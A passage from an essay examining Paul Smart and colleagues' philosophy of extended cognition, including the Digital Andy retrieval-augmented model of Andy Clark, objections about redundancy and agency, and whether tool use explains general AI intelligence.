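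People who reject the extended mind can also object to someone reading Otto's notebook as a breach of privacy, like reading a diary. The thesis matters less to whether the act is wrong than to how serious the wrong is, and perhaps to what the law should do about it.

Smart and colleagues had raised the possibility of manipulation much earlier, in the 2010 chapter. They imagine a person who loses all her biological memories after a head injury and depends entirely on external aids. Anyone who edited the aids could, in effect, give her a new set of memories. They also recommend designing such technologies to deliver the best mental performance "and, in the case of our adversaries, limitations". This is a fairly ordinary aim in a military book, but if the devices really are parts of people's minds, it amounts to proposing to impair adversaries' minds, which Smart and colleagues do not treat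 as a moral problem in the chapter.

The Real World Web also raises a question about agency. Smart wanted it to provide information before users asked for it, so the system, or whoever runs it, would influence what users thought about next.

Andrada, Clowes and Smart take up a related problem in "Varieties of transparency" (2023). They point out that the transparency people often call for in AI has two meanings, which PhilPeople's summary describes as "seeing through" a device and "seeing into" it. A driver sees through her satnav when she follows the arrow and thinks only about the road. To see into it, she would have to find out how it chose the route, and whether, say, a company had paid to send her past its shops. She becomes less likely to ask about this as the arrow gets easier to follow.

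## Language models as extended systems

In his 2017 review of extended cognition and the Internet, Smart asked whether a person can be part of a machine's cognitive machinery, reversing the idea of the Web-extended mind. He called this "human-extended machine cognition" and presented it as an entirely new kind of cognitive extension. He developed the idea in a 2018 article, *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*.

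### People as parts of a machine

Smart's main example is a bird identification program that Branson and colleagues had built a few years earlier. Recognising an indigo bunting in a photograph was hard for most people and for the image software of the time. But almost anyone can see whether a bird has a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak, and a computer can easily find which species have both. The program first analyses the photograph and names the bird without help if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it picks the question that would narrow down the candidates most, asks people, and uses their answer to choose the next question.

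Smart sets three conditions for a case like this. The process must be cognitive, people and technology must carry it out together, and the technology must be mainly in control. For the first, he adapts a test from Clark and Chalmers, by which a process counts as cognitive if we would call it cognitive had it happened in someone's head. Naming a bird from a photograph passes easily. For the second, he imagines replacing the people with software that gives the same answers. We would readily call that software part of the machine, so he sees no reason to treat the people differently. The program meets the third condition because it determines whether people are consulted and what they are asked.

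The condition about control matters because a person who uses a website to identify a bird and a website that uses a person to identify a bird may involve the same person and the same computer. In *Extended Computation*, Smart, Hall and Boniface (2021) conclude that we cannot tell from a description of the mechanism alone whose ability is being extended. It depends on what we credit with the ability. They call the computation "extended" if we credit the website and the mechanism also includes people outside it. They call it "distributed" if we credit the website and the people together, since nothing then lies outside the system.

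The difference therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the system. Who has control is a reason to prefer one description over the other, but it doesn't always settle the choice, because a birdwatcher who uploads a photograph has started the whole process for her own purposes.

Smart and colleagues also have an ethical worry about treating people as components. They quote Karl Marx's complaint that a worker uses a tool in a craft, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him".

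### Building Digital Andy

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask in *ChatGPT, extended* whether such a model can be an extended system when it draws on a store of documents. Clark, who co-wrote *The Extended Mind*, is now at the University of Sussex and still a leading defender of its thesis. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Smart prepared the data and built the system, Clowes tested it, and both wrote the paper. Clark reviewed and edited it and gave feedback.

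The system, Digital Andy, answers questions in the manner of Clark. Another group had already imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3 on his writings. Fine-tuning trains a model further, which changes its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Digital Andy instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages in an outside store and adds them to the prompt without changing the parameters.

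To build the store, Smart collected 58 works with Clark as first author, including seven books and 34 journal articles. He removed the footnotes, captions and reference lists, which left 979,769 words. That was far too much to fit in a prompt, so he divided the text once into 7,931 paragraphs and once into 1,086 longer sections. An OpenAI model then turned each chunk into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a program can compare meanings by measuring the distance between vectors.

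When a user asks, for example, whether AI systems could have extended minds, the Digital Andy app does the following:

1. It gets a vector for the question from the same OpenAI model.
2. It measures how far this vector, *q*, is from the vector *c* of each chunk, using the squared distance (*q*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *c*₂)² + … + (*q*₁₅₃₆ − *c*₁₅₃₆)².
3. It retrieves the nearest 20 paragraphs or the nearest five sections, depending on the setting.
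4. It puts together a prompt containing an instruction to use the retrieved information, the passages themselves and the user's question.
5. It sends this to a GPT model, along with a request to impersonate Clark, and displays the answer.

### What the test found

In December 2023 the team put 20 questions about Clark's work to GPT-3.5 under four conditions, two with retrieval and two without, and kept the first answer each time. The table also includes a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. "Wideware" is Clark's word for the outside resources in an extended system.

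| Retrieval | Instruction to the model | "What is wideware?" | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 paragraphs | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | Knew about Lolo |
| 5 sections | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | Did not know he had a cat |
| None | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | Did not know he had a cat |
| None | Be a helpful assistant | Did not know the term | Discussed the Germanic name | Did not know he had a cat |

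The cat example shows why chunk size matters. Lolo appears in a paragraph of a book that Clark published in 2003. The paragraph search ranked that passage first, but the section search found nothing that mentioned her. A section's vector represents everything in the section, so a brief mention of a cat hardly affects it. The section search missed the passage even though it would usually give the model more text to read. Going by the average lengths in the paper, five sections contain about 5,700 tokens and 20 paragraphs about 3,100.

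Smart and colleagues judged the answers themselves, informally. They thought the answers with retrieval were clearly better than those from the "helpful assistant" condition, but only the retrieval condition had also asked the model to impersonate Clark. The fairer comparison is with the condition that made the same request without retrieval. The team was surprised to find a much smaller gap there, which almost disappeared on some questions. With only one answer to each question, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference was chance.

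### The redundancy problem

The good answers without retrieval suggest that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Clark's philosophy in training. Otto cannot do without his notebook, but the store may add nothing to the model's answers if its contents were already learned in training.

Smart and colleagues reply by imagining that Inga has a notebook too. She remembers where the museum is, but this time she looks it up and acts on what she reads. They see no good reason to say that the notebook extends Otto's mind but not hers. Similarly, someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper may also be able to do it in her head, but that ability does not change how she did it on paper.

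The reply works only if the model uses the passages. If Inga reads the page, ignores it and relies on her memory, the notebook has contributed nothing. Smart and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that Digital Andy uses the passages. Its answers sometimes mentioned "retrieved information" even though the prompt told it not to. Retrieval also improved its answer about the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle for predictive processing of why people don't just sit in a dark room if brains try to avoid surprise. Without retrieval, the model did not connect the puzzle with predictive processing.

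The answer about Lolo, the cat, is better evidence than either. The model could give it only when it had the right paragraph, so at least that answer must have come from the store. A simple further test would be to change the cat's name in the database and see whether the answer changed too. Smart and colleagues also point out that the problem comes from choosing a famous philosopher. A store of unpublished papers would avoid it.

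### The agency problem

The second objection is about who does the looking up. Otto decides to consult his notebook, but in Digital Andy the app receives the question, searches the database and writes the prompt, and the GPT model just gets the result. Every step begins and ends with the app, so one could just as well say that the model is part of the app's extended machinery.

Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about a version of this problem in which someone called George looks things up for Otto. It answered that Otto's mind could still be extended. Smart and colleagues do not treat this answer as settling the matter, nor should they, since Digital Andy draws on the same literature as they do. They allow that George might be part of Otto's extended mind if he responds to Otto's requests or anticipates what Otto will need. But the app does not respond to the model's requests or anticipate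 what the model will need.

The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system, meaning one whose machinery includes external resources. According to a footnote, the authors disagree about how important the agency problem is, though it does not name who disagrees, and this part of the paper gives the views of Smart, the lead author. His verdict is consistent with his 2018 article, which required the machine to be in control. Digital Andy fails that test, whereas the bird program passes because it decides when to ask for help.

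A strict version of this requirement, under which a process can extend someone's mind only if that person starts it, would exclude much of what a headset displayed in Smart's own Real World Web, which would show people information unasked. The allowance for a George who anticipates Otto's needs lets Smart avoid this problem, but it also weakens the case against Digital Andy, because the app searches for whatever the model is about to need. The remaining objection is that the app searches on behalf of the user, who asked the question, and not on behalf of the model.

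The paper also uses the name "Digital Andy" inconsistently. It means the GPT model together with the retrieved information when the paper describes the system, but the GPT model alone when the paper discusses agency. Under the first definition, the retrieved passages are already part of Digital Andy, so by the 2021 distinction they could not extend it. The agency problem arises only under the second definition.

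### Models that do their own searching

Other systems avoid the objection. In "active RAG", which Jiang and colleagues described in 2023, the model first drafts an answer, and the probabilities of its tokens indicate the model's confidence. If they are low, the system runs a search and the model uses the results to write a new draft. This also deals with redundancy, because the system searches only when the model's own knowledge seems inadequate.

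Software outside the model still has to run the search. That seems no more of a problem than Otto needing his hands to turn the pages, as long as something in the model causes the search. A stronger case is a model that generates its own search terms, processes the results and determines whether to search again. When *ChatGPT, extended* came out in 2025, ChatGPT could already search the Web without an explicit instruction. By 2026 the leading models routinely searched, ran code and operated other software, and Smart and Clowes wrote that LLMs "already trade in various forms of extended intelligence".

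"The Gift of Language", a 2025 chapter on the same subject, is more favourable. Its abstract on PhilPeople suggests that some LLMs are extended cognitive or computational systems, and its main examples are models that use RAG and online tools. The chapter differs in emphasis from the *Synthese* paper but need not contradict it, since the paper denies that one RAG system, Digital Andy, is extended but is open to the possibility that others are.

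### General intelligence as skill with tools

In *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, Smart and Clowes extend the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do a wide variety of cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical person. They suggest that such a system could specialize in a single task, building extended mechanisms, and get its other abilities through those mechanisms instead of having them all inside it. Their three examples all depend on the model's skill with language.

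The first is step-by-step reasoning. An LLM is more likely to solve a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, because each step becomes part of the text it works from next. Smart and Clowes compare this to a person working something out on paper.

In the second example, the model uses other software. A model that cannot interpret images might send a picture to a vision program and use the description it returns to form its next query. A model that lacks a fact can use a search engine in much the same way.

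The third is writing code. LLMs have notoriously miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they receive words as tokens rather than individual letters. But a model can write a three-line program that counts the letters, have a code interpreter run it, and report the answer. Smart and Clowes think it would then be wrong to say that the model cannot count letters.

### Is a model's own output outside it?

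Step-by-step reasoning is the least convincing of the three as a case of extension. An LLM writes everything one token at a time, using the text so far to choose the next token, whether it is solving an equation or writing a birthday greeting. If its output counts as external, almost everything it writes involves an extended mechanism. Smart and Clowes could reply that only some of this text helps the model solve a problem, but that would not show that the helpful text is external to the model.

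A model's intermediate steps look at least as much like inner speech as like notes on paper. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida, explores the idea that LLMs could perform some functions of inner speech within a larger cognitive system. People who silently talk themselves through a problem are using language to help them think, and this can be explained without the extended mind.

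Otto's skin gives a rough boundary, and his notebook is clearly outside it. An LLM has no skin, so its boundary could be drawn in more than one place. The text it has just written is outside a boundary drawn around the trained network, as is everything else in its prompt, but inside one drawn around the whole running program.

Search engines and code interpreters are easier cases, though not entirely straightforward. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Sean Trott notes that many commercial LLMs come with access to a search engine or a Python shell, which runs code. The shell is part of ChatGPT if "ChatGPT" means the product, but outside it if the name means the network. On the first reading, counting letters with the shell is no more an extended ability than adding is for a calculator. Smart and Clowes need the second reading, and a reason to credit the network with the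 result.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) gives a different account of cases where the other party is a person. It uses the term "midtention" for a hybrid form of agency that can arise when a person and an LLM work together closely. Suppose a novelist accepts a model's suggestion for the end of a sentence, and the suggestion changes what she wants the scene to be about. Calling the model a tool that serves her intention leaves out that it helped to form that intention. Such cases are difficult for Smart's approach, which looks for one owner of the ability and asks what lies outside that owner. He could still say that the novelist is in charge, since she can reject the suggestion, but control is harder to assign when the exchange has partly shaped what she wants.

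### Does tool use explain generality?

To use a code interpreter well, a model has to understand the problem, see that a program would help, write the right program and notice if the result makes no sense. A system that can do this for almost any task already seems fairly general, so Smart and Clowes risk assuming the general intelligence they are trying to explain.

They would probably answer that the model needs skill with language, including programming languages, which is a narrower ability. This is partly right, because delegating a task can require much less skill than doing it. Someone can write a program to find the millionth prime number without being able to find it herself. But delegation works best for tasks with a clear method. A model asked to judge whether a friend's apology is sincere has no obvious program to call, and would have to rely on what it learned in training.

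Some of the progress has come from better models, without outside help. In 2020 Floridi and Chiriatti reported that GPT-3 could solve *x* + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the answer to *x* + 40000 = 100000. By 2025 Smart and colleagues could not get ChatGPT to repeat the mistake. Smart and Clowes can accept this because they expect larger models to be both more capable on their own and better at using their surroundings. But a model's growing range of abilities is therefore not in itself evidence for their view.

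Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that language may be the key both to more general AI and to central aspects of human intelligence. That could be true even if language had its effects entirely inside the network, so it does not show that outside resources make a model more general. Showing that would require testing the same model on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, with and without its tools, to see how much of its range it kept without them. Smart and Clowes do not report such a comparison.
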